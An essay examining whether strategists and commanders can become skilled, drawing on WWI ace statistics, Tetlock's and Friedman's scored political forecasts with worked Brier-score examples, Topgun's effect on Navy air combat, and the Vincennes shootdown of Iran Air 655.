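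Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Theory of aces*, tested the idea on the records of 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War. Germany credited them with 6,759 victories, and 810 of the pilots were killed or captured. The pilots therefore lost about 10.7 percent of the fights that ended in a recorded victory or defeat. If every pilot had run that risk in every fight, any one of them would have had a chance of about 1 in 8,500 of winning 80 in a row, the total reached by the highest scorer, Manfred von Richthofen. With so many pilots, there would have been a 29 percent chance that at least one would do it, so luck alone could explain even Richthofen's record.

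Pilots lost about 25 percent of their first fights but only 7 percent of their fifth, and the rate eventually levelled off at around 3 percent. Assuming that each pilot had a fixed level of skill, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that Richthofen's risk of defeat was 2.5 percent per fight, and that about 27 percent of pilots were as good or better. They conclude that the top scores were mostly luck. This is a fair conclusion about the best pilots, but their figures also imply large differences between good and poor pilots. A pilot with a 2.5 percent risk has an 88 percent chance of surviving five fights, while one with a 25 percent risk has a 24 percent chance.

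### Selection and missing counterfactuals

The pilots' risk may have fallen because they learned from each fight, or because the weaker ones died early and left the better ones behind. This second process, selection, can make veterans better as a group than beginners even if no individual has learned anything. Simkin and Roychowdhury think that both processes were at work, but that they cannot tell from their data how much each contributed. Selection also makes it hard to tell how much of the quality of veteran generals and politicians comes from experience, because armies dismiss some commanders who lose and voters remove some politicians who fail.

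Selection also removes feedback. As *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (2015) points out, a pilot can fight only until his first defeat. A chess player who loses can study the game and try something else the next day, so he may learn more from his losses than from his wins. A pilot who makes a fatal mistake learns nothing from it, and his squadron may never find out what it was.

Luck can also decide who gets promoted. Deutsch and Madow (1961), in *A note on the appearance of wisdom in large bureaucratic organizations*, asked whether chance alone could make someone in a large bureaucracy look wise. If 1,000 officials each make ten yes-or-no decisions by tossing a coin, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. That official's superiors will probably promote him, and his record will encourage him to trust his own judgement.

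Even people who keep their posts see only part of the feedback they need. Larrick and Feiler give the example of managers who see how the people they hired perform but not how the people they rejected would have performed. To learn whether a degree from a famous university predicts success, a manager would need results for people with and without one. An army that promotes officers for a confident manner has the same problem, since it never sees how the quieter officers it passed over would have commanded.

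Some policies can be judged only against a counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a different choice. When a government stations troops on an ally's border to deter an attack and no attack comes, the troops may have prevented one or the enemy may never have planned one. Because the border is peaceful either way, the government can seldom be sure that deterrence has worked, although an attack would show that it had failed.

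People must also agree on what counts as success, and this was difficult even in air combat. Simkin and Roychowdhury report that Britain gave its pilots credit for "moral" victories, such as driving an enemy aircraft down out of control. If three British pilots shot down one aircraft together, each received a full victory. France allowed shared victories but not moral ones. Germany officially allowed neither, but historians have found cases where it credited three victories when the Allies had lost only one or two aircraft. When two German pilots claimed the same aircraft, rank or a higher score sometimes helped decide who got the credit, which would have raised the scores of men who were already famous.

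Success in a war is harder to define than success in a dogfight. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, North Vietnam and the Viet Cong suffered heavy losses and failed to hold the cities they attacked, but the offensive turned many Americans against the war. A North Vietnamese planner could reasonably have learned either to repeat such an attack or never to try it again.

### Where strategists can get real feedback

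These difficulties would rule out almost all skill in war if whole wars were the only practice, but a single war contains thousands of smaller decisions, many with quick results. An artillery observer sees where a shell lands and corrects the next one. A patrol leader who chooses a bad route may find out within the hour, and a supply officer knows by evening whether the fuel arrived. Politicians have similar tasks, such as counting votes before a bill reaches the floor. These people get feedback, and where the cues are valid they can become skilled as fire commanders do.

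The feedback applies only to the kind of decision that produced it. An observer who has corrected ten thousand shells has learned how to hit targets, but not whether destroying them will bring the enemy to negotiate. Like Kahneman's intelligence analysts, senior commanders who have spent years on the smaller decisions may therefore become overconfident about the larger ones.

Exercises can provide real feedback if something other than opinion determines the result. In realistic training such as the US Navy's Topgun school, pilots fly against skilled opponents and then go over what happened. But in a war game where an umpire decides whether an attack succeeds, the players learn what the umpire believes. If the umpire is wrong about the enemy, players who do well in the game may be learning tactics that would fail in a real war.

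People can also learn from the experience of others, which Larrick and Feiler call collective learning. Their example is poisonous mushrooms, which people can safely learn about only from someone else's mistake. Collective learning works best when people try different methods, compare the results and teach the methods that worked to beginners, who then practise with feedback of their own. Armies on the Western Front were in a position to learn this way between 1914 and 1918, because many units attacked similar trenches in different ways and the results showed within days. But a profession can also pass on an error. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and patients who would have recovered anyway seemed to confirm that the treatment worked.

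Armies cannot compare grand strategies the way they compare methods of attacking a trench, so officers rely heavily on history at that level. History gives them facts and possibilities they might never think of, but little feedback. They usually know how a campaign ended before they study the decisions, so they cannot find out whether they would have judged them correctly. They also read mostly about famous campaigns, and each campaign had only one outcome. A teacher can improve on this by hiding the ending and making students commit to a decision first. The students then learn whether their decision matches what happened, but not what their own plan would have achieved.

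Fire commanders also learn from fires they have only imagined or discussed, but they keep fighting real ones and use them to correct what they imagined. A general may spend a career imagining a war that never happens, and his colleagues cannot tell him where he is wrong because they have not fought it either.

Strategists can get some feedback without fighting more wars by predicting the consequences of their decisions. A minister who writes down that sanctions have a 70 percent chance of bringing a rival to talks within a year will know by then whether the talks began. One such prediction shows very little, but several hundred would show whether the minister's probabilities are reliable.

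## What scored political forecasts show

Since the 1980s, researchers have persuaded thousands of experts, officials and volunteers to attach a probability to each of their predictions and then find out what happened. Forecasting has produced more judgements that an outsider can score than any other part of a strategist's work.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. Luck tends to even out over many forecasts, so researchers can measure two separate abilities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

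Suppose a foreign ministry asks its analysts 50 yes-or-no questions about the coming year, and 10 of the events happen. Alice answers 20 percent every time. She is perfectly calibrated, because 20 percent of the events happened, but she cannot tell the minister which ones to prepare for. Ben says 60 percent on 10 questions, and 6 of those events happen. He says 10 percent on the other 40, and 4 of those happen. Ben is calibrated too, but he also discriminates, meaning that he gives higher probabilities to the events that are more likely to happen.

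The Brier score combines both abilities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Alice's squared gap is 0.64 for each of the 10 events that happened and 0.04 for each of the 40 that did not, which gives her a score of 0.16. Ben's squared gaps total 2.4 for his 10 bold forecasts and 3.6 for the other 40, which gives him a score of 0.12.

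Carol sorts the questions exactly as Ben does, but she says 100 percent where he says 60 and 0 percent where he says 10. She is wrong on eight questions and loses a full point on each, so she scores 0.16. She knows as much as Ben, but she is overconfident, so she scores no better than Alice, who knows only the overall frequency.

In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed how to split the score into three parts:

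Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events with that probability happened.
- Uncertainty is f × (1 − f), where f is the share of all the events that happened. It depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.
- Resolution measures discrimination. It is the average squared gap between how often events happened at each stated probability and how often they happened overall.

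| | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Carol | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, which is 25 percent for both Ben and Carol. Comparing scores across studies is risky because uncertainty depends on how often the events happen. Alice's method of always stating the overall frequency would have scored 0.25 if half the events had happened, and about 0.05 if only 5 percent had.

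### Tetlock's experts and the chimpanzee

Kahneman and Klein based their view of political forecasting on the work of Philip Tetlock, who published his results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. From the late 1980s he collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends, including journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

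Most questions offered three outcomes. For example, a government might lose, keep or gain strength at the next election, and economic growth might fall below, within or above a stated range. Experts divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each seemed. The main questions concerned events one, three or five years ahead, and Tetlock could determine the answers to most of them by 2003.

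Tetlock has written that his study collected almost 28,000 predictions, while others put the number at 82,361. The smaller figure is the number of questions answered, and the larger is the number of probabilities given. An expert normally gave three probabilities per question, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

The experts in Tetlock's study did slightly better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that people often cite the study as showing that the experts did no better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and write that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

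The chimpanzee baseline was also harder to beat than it sounds. It gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Exactly one of the three always happens, so this rule is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, averaged over the outcomes, is 0.22. A chimpanzee that actually threw a dart and gave the outcome it hit a probability of 100% would do worse, scoring 0.44 on average. Experts who know something but are too sure of it, as Carol was, can easily end up near 0.22, so a narrow win over the chimpanzee does not mean that they knew almost nothing.

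Tetlock also compared the experts with Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse, a result Collins thinks commentators too rarely mention. But specialists forecasting in their own field were hardly better than well-read people from other fields. A China specialist could forecast Canadian politics about as well as a Canada specialist could. Some knowledge of politics evidently improves forecasts a good deal, but years of further specialisation add little.

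Simple statistical rules beat both groups. One rule predicted that the recent past would continue, and more elaborate statistical models did better still. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that summarised the book, reports that people overestimated the probability of change, and that specialists did this more than non-specialists. One likely reason is that specialists can think of more ways a government might fall.

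The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), objected that the choice of questions made experts look worse than they are. Tetlock asked about matters on which informed people disagreed. He did not offer answers that any expert would know to be absurd, such as growth of a million percent, so a random guess could not land on one. This is a good objection to the comparison with chance, but it has much less force against the comparison with statistical rules, because the rules were tested on the same questions as the experts.

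Tetlock did find that one thing, style of thinking, separated better forecasters from worse ones. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called some experts hedgehogs, because they applied one big idea everywhere, and others foxes, because they drew on many smaller ideas and distrusted grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs.

Foxes also learned more from surprises than hedgehogs did. After an unexpected event, foxes changed their minds by about 59 percent of the amount that the rules of probability required, given their earlier beliefs, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. Many experts also remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they had. Others said that the event had almost gone their way, or that they had made the right mistake by erring on the side of caution. Experts who did not believe they had been wrong could learn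 little from feedback. Hedgehogs still scored worse than foxes after Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for several of these defences.

Open-mindedness also had a drawback. Tetlock asked some experts to break a question, such as whether Canada would split up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58 across the experts and 2.09 among foxes, who found too many of the scenarios plausible. Even after the foxes had scaled their probabilities to add up to 1, they forecast no better than hedgehogs.

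CXO Advisory reports that forecasters who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. The correlation does not show which came first. Broadcasters may choose guests who sound certain, or attention may make people surer of themselves. Either way, famous commentators get plenty of encouragement unrelated to their accuracy.

### Forecasts of less than a year

Tetlock's experts were answering a survey. They had little reason to spend long on a question, and he had promised them anonymity. He later took part in a very different test, a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015 with five teams and a control group. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events between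 a month and a year ahead. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers tried to choose questions on which a sensible forecast would lie between 10 and 90 percent.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and, after each year, moved the most accurate 2 percent into elite teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues described these "superforecasters" in 2015. About 70 percent of them kept their rank from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2 percent would have. Luck cannot explain the 70 percent figure, but it does not measure individual talent alone, because working in elite teams must have helped some of them stay at the top.

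The tournament gave forecasters things that political experts seldom get: hundreds of precise questions, results within months and individual scores. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that about an hour of training had improved accuracy by about 10 percent. He thought that practice in making forecasts mattered more in the long run, and compared it to learning to ride a bicycle.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally included a version of the claim, still sometimes repeated, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. Its correction attributes the result to the project's best method of combining many people's forecasts. Such a method removes much of the random error in individual judgements, so its success does not show that any one volunteer could outperform an analyst.

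Analysts can forecast well as part of their work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had written a numerical probability beside each forecast in the internal versions of their reports, and outside specialists later judged what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074. If any probability above 50 percent counts as a "yes", the analysts were right 94 percent of the time. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best group in Tetlock's study.

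The Canadians were also underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the probabilities would have fitted the outcomes much better if the analysts had written 90 percent where they wrote 75, and 100 where they wrote 90. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy, which suggests professional caution. Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, whereas experience had made no difference in Tetlock's study.

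Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that Tetlock's experts and the Canadians had faced different tasks. Tetlock's experts had done worst on forecasts of five years or more, while 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead. The Canadians also had to defend their forecasts to their managers. More than half of their forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Specialists had rated 55 percent of them as "harder", but only after the results were in, when it is difficult to remember how uncertain the outcomes had looked. The best teams in the IARPA tournament achieved scores similar to the Canadians' over similar periods.

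Another reason for caution about the 76 percent is that analysts often word a forecast so that it comes true if nothing happens. In one Canadian example, analysts predicted that distrust between a country and an armed group would almost certainly keep them from forming a stronger alliance. A rule that always predicts no change would get this right. Mandel and Barnes did not test the analysts against such a rule, though one did better than Tetlock's experts.

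In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". They could score 2,013 of these and again found good discrimination, good calibration and some underconfidence. They rejected the idea that the analysts had done well mainly because the topics were easy, partly because the analysts did as well on the key judgements that lead a report as on other judgements. This makes it less likely that trivial forecasts inflated the scores, although important questions can be easy too.

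Few agencies could say whether their own analysts are as good. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

### Officials' first impressions

An analyst drafted each Canadian forecast, often after consulting colleagues, and a manager reviewed it, so the forecasts are weak evidence about intuition. The best evidence comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), in which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested how well national security officials judge uncertainty when they answer quickly.

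Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges and schools in Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. About three quarters were serving in the armed forces, many of them at the stage when officers become colonels. The rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other departments. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as "NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined", and estimated the chance that each was true. The officials made 63,130 judgements in all.

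The officials were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true about 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Ordinary Americans whom Friedman recruited online to take the same survey as one group of officers were about equally overconfident. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were much less so. Events they gave a 95 percent chance happened about 85 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the officials.

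The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50 percent to everything would have scored 0.25, and 68 percent of the officials did worse than that. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but like Carol, they lost the benefit of it through overconfidence. Friedman calculated that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

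The officials also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman gave half the officials in some groups a statement such as "Boko Haram has killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010" and gave the other half the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. They added up to 110 percent, and the total was above 100 for 244 of the 280 questions he tested this way. He calls this a bias towards false positives. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for rockets. Friedman suggests that asking how likely each use was, instead of only about a nuclear programme, would have made that mistake less likely.

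Some of the overconfidence was easy to reduce. Friedman had a random selection of officials first spend about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for officials who had not read it. About 91 percent of the improvement came from their being less certain. Their average was still worse than 0.25, and because each official took only one survey, nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

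These results are limited because the officials answered quickly, with nothing at stake, and almost all the statements concerned present facts. Misjudging which armed group has killed more people shows a gap in knowledge and too much confidence, but it is not a failed prediction. About 2,500 of the judgements were real forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials were even more overconfident on these, although the forecasts may have been harder.

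The Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials worked under different conditions, so neither group alone shows how good security professionals are. The analysts worked within their own region, took their time and expected a manager to question them, while the officials gave first impressions on subjects from all over the world. The contrast suggests that the skill lies largely in the procedure, and that an official's immediate sense of being 90 percent sure deserves little weight until someone has scored it. Most of these officials had never been scored, and every group told Friedman that this kind of feedback was new to them.

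### Twenty-five years ahead

Nearly all of this evidence covers forecasts of five years or less, because researchers rarely wait longer. Old long-range predictions that people made for other purposes are of limited help. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has pointed out that they are often too vague to score, and that the statistics needed to check them may no longer exist.

In 1988 and 1997, almost as an afterthought, Tetlock asked small groups some longer-range questions, and by 2022 he could score the answers. He and his colleagues chose subjects that change slowly. They asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also asked about changes to borders, including secession. Some forecasters might know which states were trying to build a bomb, so they had a better chance of getting these questions right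 than of naming the American president 25 years ahead.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did well. Their average Brier score across the three periods was 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters, most of whom were also highly educated in related fields. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated, and the specialists' advantage came from discrimination, with a resolution of 0.046, twice that of the others. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists.

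*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports another measure of discrimination. It is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. On the 25-year proliferation questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, a wider gap than at shorter ranges.

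Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders. Their average score was 0.097 and the non-specialists' was 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce. Errors also grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation. Building a nuclear weapon takes years of visible effort and expensive equipment, which gives early cues, whereas a border can move because one government collapses or another decides to invade.

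These results are tentative. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them proliferation specialists, and 34 took part in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. The main weakness is that the proliferation result depends on three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. Tetlock and his colleagues describe the questions as easy ones from a quiet period of history and present the study as a proof of concept.

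A single event could also have reversed the ranking of proliferation specialists and non-specialists. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 percent on average, and the non-specialists put it at 18 percent. The specialists scored better because no one used such a weapon. If a nuclear war had broken out between 2007 and 2022, they would have scored slightly worse. An average over many questions can hide a forecaster's failure on the most important one, and Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts who were wrong just once, about a third world war, could expect no praise.

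The forecasters in Tetlock's study gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but usually raised them by less than the formula for cumulative risk requires. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A yearly risk of 1 percent becomes 63 percent over a century. The proliferation specialists came closest to following this formula.

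### Is the task impossible?

Kahneman and Klein inferred from the failure of Tetlock's experts that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Scored forecasts let us test whether the experts failed because politics is too unpredictable or because they were poor forecasters.

Forecasts can be compared roughly by the share of variation in outcomes they explain. The figures for the long-range study are resolution divided by uncertainty and combine forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years.

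| Forecasters | How far ahead | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Mostly under a year | 76% |
| Best group in Tetlock's 2005 study | Mostly one to five years | About 20% |
| Proliferation specialists | 5 to 25 years | 59% |
| Non-specialists on proliferation | 5 to 25 years | 30% |
| Border specialists | 5 to 25 years | 26% |
| Non-specialists on borders | 5 to 25 years | 30% |

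The questions differed so much that small gaps between these rows mean nothing. Still, the figures do not fall steadily as the time span grows. Forecasts on any one kind of question become less accurate the further ahead they look, but the kind of question can matter more than the number of years. For example, it may be easier to forecast whether Brazil will have a nuclear weapon in 25 years than whether its finance minister will still be in office in three years.

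Two results from the 2005 study count against the inference. First, statistical rules predicted the same events better than the experts did, so those events contained regularities that the experts had failed to use. Second, hedgehogs did worse than foxes, although both faced the same world. But the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs. Averaging the forecasts could not have made the world more predictable, so much of the error must have come from the hedgehogs themselves.

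Kahneman and Klein went too far in treating the experts' failure as proof that prediction is impossible, but a weaker version of their claim holds. The rules that beat the experts worked largely by assuming that things would stay the same or keep changing at their usual rate. Such rules do have predictive power, but they are least useful for the events that strategists most want to foresee, such as revolutions and surprise attacks. The only good evidence of skill at forecasting 25 years ahead comes from questions that Tetlock chose because they looked answerable. No study has shown that anyone can foresee a particular leader's decision a decade ahead, which is the kind of event Kahneman and Klein had in mind when they cited Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

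Their warning about intuition is better supported than their claim about the environment. Forecasters who predict events a few months ahead can make hundreds of predictions and see the results. There is good evidence that some of them become skilled, though mostly through careful work rather than snap judgement. At longer ranges, the cues may be valid, but forecasters still can't get enough practice. A proliferation specialist who answered Tetlock's questions in 1997, when she was 40, had to wait until she was 65 to check the last of them.

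## War: reliable skill in combat, doubtful skill above it

Kahneman and Klein call warfare a high-validity environment, but a fighter pilot, a general planning a campaign and a president deciding whether to invade rely on different cues and get different feedback. The evidence of skill is best for combat itself, because engagements are numerous and short.

### First battles

The US Army mostly did not do well in the opening battles of its wars, which suggests that ordinary service in an army is not enough to make people skilled at combat. The historian John Shy reviewed ten of these battles, fought between 1776 and 1965, in a chapter for *America's First Battles* (1986). Watts sets out the results.

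| Result | Battles |
|---|---|
| Defeat | Long Island (1776), Queenston Heights (1812), Bull Run (1861), Kasserine Pass (1943), Osan to the Naktong River (1950) |
| Costly victory | San Juan Hill and El Caney (1898), Cantigny (1918), Buna (1942–43), Ia Drang (1965) |
| Cheaper victory | Palo Alto and Resaca de la Palma (1846) |

Even in the victory with lower losses, the army lost nearly 10 percent of its force. Shy did not think the soldiers lacked courage. Only a few units collapsed before they came under severe pressure, and many learned quickly under fire what nobody had taught them. He was unsure how much difference better training would have made.

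The book's editors chose these ten battles partly to suit the army's concerns in the early 1980s, so they are not a random sample, and the contributors disagreed about the choice. For example, Long Island represents the Revolutionary War, although Lexington, Concord and Bunker Hill came earlier. Results also depend on the opponent. At Kasserine inexperienced Americans met German veterans, but at Bull Run both armies were new to war, so an inexperienced army would win whichever side won.

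The 90th Infantry Division trained for two years before it landed in Normandy in June 1944. In its first six weeks of combat, it lost as many infantry soldiers as it had started with and one and a half times its original number of infantry officers, including replacements. A lieutenant could expect to last two weeks that summer, but ten weeks five months later. The Germans were weaker by then and the terrain was different, so learning may not explain the whole change. William DePuy, who served in the division and later ran the army's training, concluded that units could learn to fight, but that far too many men had been lost while they learned.

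### Topgun

The best evidence that training can replace this kind of experience comes from the air war over Vietnam. Between October 1967 and October 1968, the last 13 months of the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign, the US Navy's F-4 Phantoms shot down three North Vietnamese MiG fighters, and MiGs shot down six F-4s. The Navy's older F-8 fighters shot down six MiGs in the same period without a loss.

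The Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out what was wrong. His team made 242 recommendations. It found poor quality control in the missile factories, and sailors who handled delicate missiles as if they were bombs. Repeated take-offs and landings on carriers also damaged the missiles. The team also found that F-4 crews often lacked the training and tactics to fight smaller, more agile aircraft.

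One result was the Navy's Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, which opened near San Diego in late 1968. Its students spent 75 hours in the classroom and 45 in the air, where they flew mock combat against instructors whose aircraft resembled MiGs in size and performance. By the middle of 1972, more than 200 naval aviators had taken the course and gone back to teach their squadrons. Between January 1972 and January 1973, Navy F-4s shot down 24 MiGs and lost two aircraft to them.

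Watts calls this a 24-fold improvement, because the ratio of kills to losses rose from 1:2 to 12:1. The exact factor means little with numbers this small, since one more American loss in the second period would have cut it to 16. But luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. The two periods together had 27 kills and eight losses. If chance alone had distributed the losses among these 35 results, six or more would have fallen among the first period's nine results only about once in 800 times.

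The change need not have come from the training. Watts thinks the comparison is as close to a controlled experiment as real combat offers, because the Navy was flying the same type of aircraft against the same enemy over the same parts of North Vietnam. The main differences he finds are Topgun, a better version of the Sidewinder missile and a North Vietnamese fighter force that had grown from 150 aircraft to about 265. Such rapid growth may have put more inexperienced pilots in the MiGs. The Navy may also have corrected some of the other faults Ault had found.

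The missile's effect is hard to separate from the training's, because Topgun taught crews which missile to use. Instructors told them to prefer the Sidewinder to the unreliable Sparrow, and only one of the 24 kills involved a Sparrow. The lack of a gun, which many people blamed for the F-4's poor record, cannot explain the change, because the Navy's F-4s still had no gun in 1972.

The US Air Force provides a rough control group. It also flew F-4s against North Vietnam, but it did not set up its first squadron of mock enemies until October 1972, and its ratio of kills to losses in the last year of the air war was worse than the Navy's. In interviews after the war, Air Force F-4 crews named the Navy's training programme as the most important reason for the difference. As rivals of the Navy, they had no wish to flatter it, although blaming their training may have been easier than blaming themselves.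 The comparison is imperfect because the two services used different versions of the Sidewinder missile and often flew over different areas.

Topgun also helps show whether veterans are better because they have learned or because the weaker pilots have died, which the records of First World War pilots left unclear. American crews did very little air fighting over North Vietnam between late 1968 and early 1972, so the Navy's squadrons improved without combat removing their weaker pilots. The choice of students cannot explain the improvement either, because the figures cover all the Navy's F-4 squadrons, not only Topgun graduates.

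The early improvement from this training must have come from practice against good opponents and from going over each fight with an instructor afterwards. Accounts of the training often stress instrumented ranges, which record a mock fight and replay it on a screen, but the Navy received its first one in the autumn of 1972, too late to affect the fighting that spring and summer. These ranges later made feedback much more objective by showing who had shot whom.

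Air combat meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Physics limits what a fighter can do, and Watts writes that pilots have added few, if any, basic manoeuvres since 1964, so the cues a pilot learns stay valid. A mock fight lasts minutes, and a pilot can try again the same day.

The other services copied the method. Richard Suter, an Air Force officer, had noticed that most aircrew losses since the First World War had come in a crew's first ten missions. In 1975 he helped to found Red Flag, an exercise meant to give crews the equivalent of those ten missions in two weeks. From 1981 the army sent whole battalions to the Californian desert to fight mock battles against a unit stationed there to play the enemy.

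Watts credits this training with much of the American success against Iraq in 1991. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for Topgun. American forces also had better tanks and control of the air, and they had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the main ground attack.

Topgun counts against the claim that human fighters became skilled without a simulator. Its mock dogfights were a simulator in the relevant sense, because crews could practise in them repeatedly and what they learned held in real combat. Navy crews were poor at air combat before they had this training, despite years of flying, and became very good soon after it began. The simulation did not need to be perfect, since the instructors playing the enemy were Americans flying American aircraft.

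### Friend or enemy?

A tactical commander may have to decide whether an aircraft is hostile before shooting it down, and people get much less useful practice at making that decision than at shooting aircraft down.

*Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) studied officers and sailors who make this judgement on US Navy cruisers. Aegis is the ships' system of radars, computers and missiles, which the crew runs from a room called the combat information centre. The researchers interviewed 31 experienced people about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions.

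Of these decisions, 103 were about what was happening, such as what an approaching aircraft intended. The crews made all of them by matching the situation to features they knew or by building a story that explained the facts. When they had to choose an action, recognition produced 95 percent of the options, and they compared several options in only 5 percent of the decisions. They worked much as Klein's fire commanders did. But the interviews relied on memory and did not measure how often the decisions were right.

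Judging whether an aircraft is a threat seems harder than fighting a fire. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that a crew would ideally use about a dozen pieces of information to judge an aircraft, and that two or three are rarely enough. Crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many harmless and threatening aircraft fly between those heights. A low-flying aircraft may slow down to aim or for some innocent reason.

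Two American captains made opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the captain of the USS *Stark* did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles then killed dozens of his crew. The following year, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the downing almost second by second. On the morning of 3 July, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. The flight left 27 minutes late, and its course took it towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide what to do.

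An operator picked up an identification signal of a kind used by Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because he had left his equipment trained on the airfield. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. One officer said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. Then a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, and three others also thought so. The ship's tapes show that it was climbing the whole time and had passed 12,000 feet. Rogers fired 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

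Four people thought that a climbing aircraft was descending. The official investigators, quoted by Collins in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*, concluded that once the crew believed it was an F-14, someone had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". A psychologist who advised Congress agreed, and compared the crew to people in an experiment who fail to notice that a playing card is the wrong colour.

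Klein found this unconvincing. In the month before the shootdown, American forces in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. About 83 percent of the challenges were to Iranian military aircraft, and only two (1.3 percent) were to commercial ones. He argued that the crew therefore had good reason to expect a military aircraft. Klein thought that if Rogers had held his fire and an F-14 had attacked, the same researchers would have accused him of ignoring the odds. Because they could use their theory to fault either decision, it is a weak explanation of the one he made.

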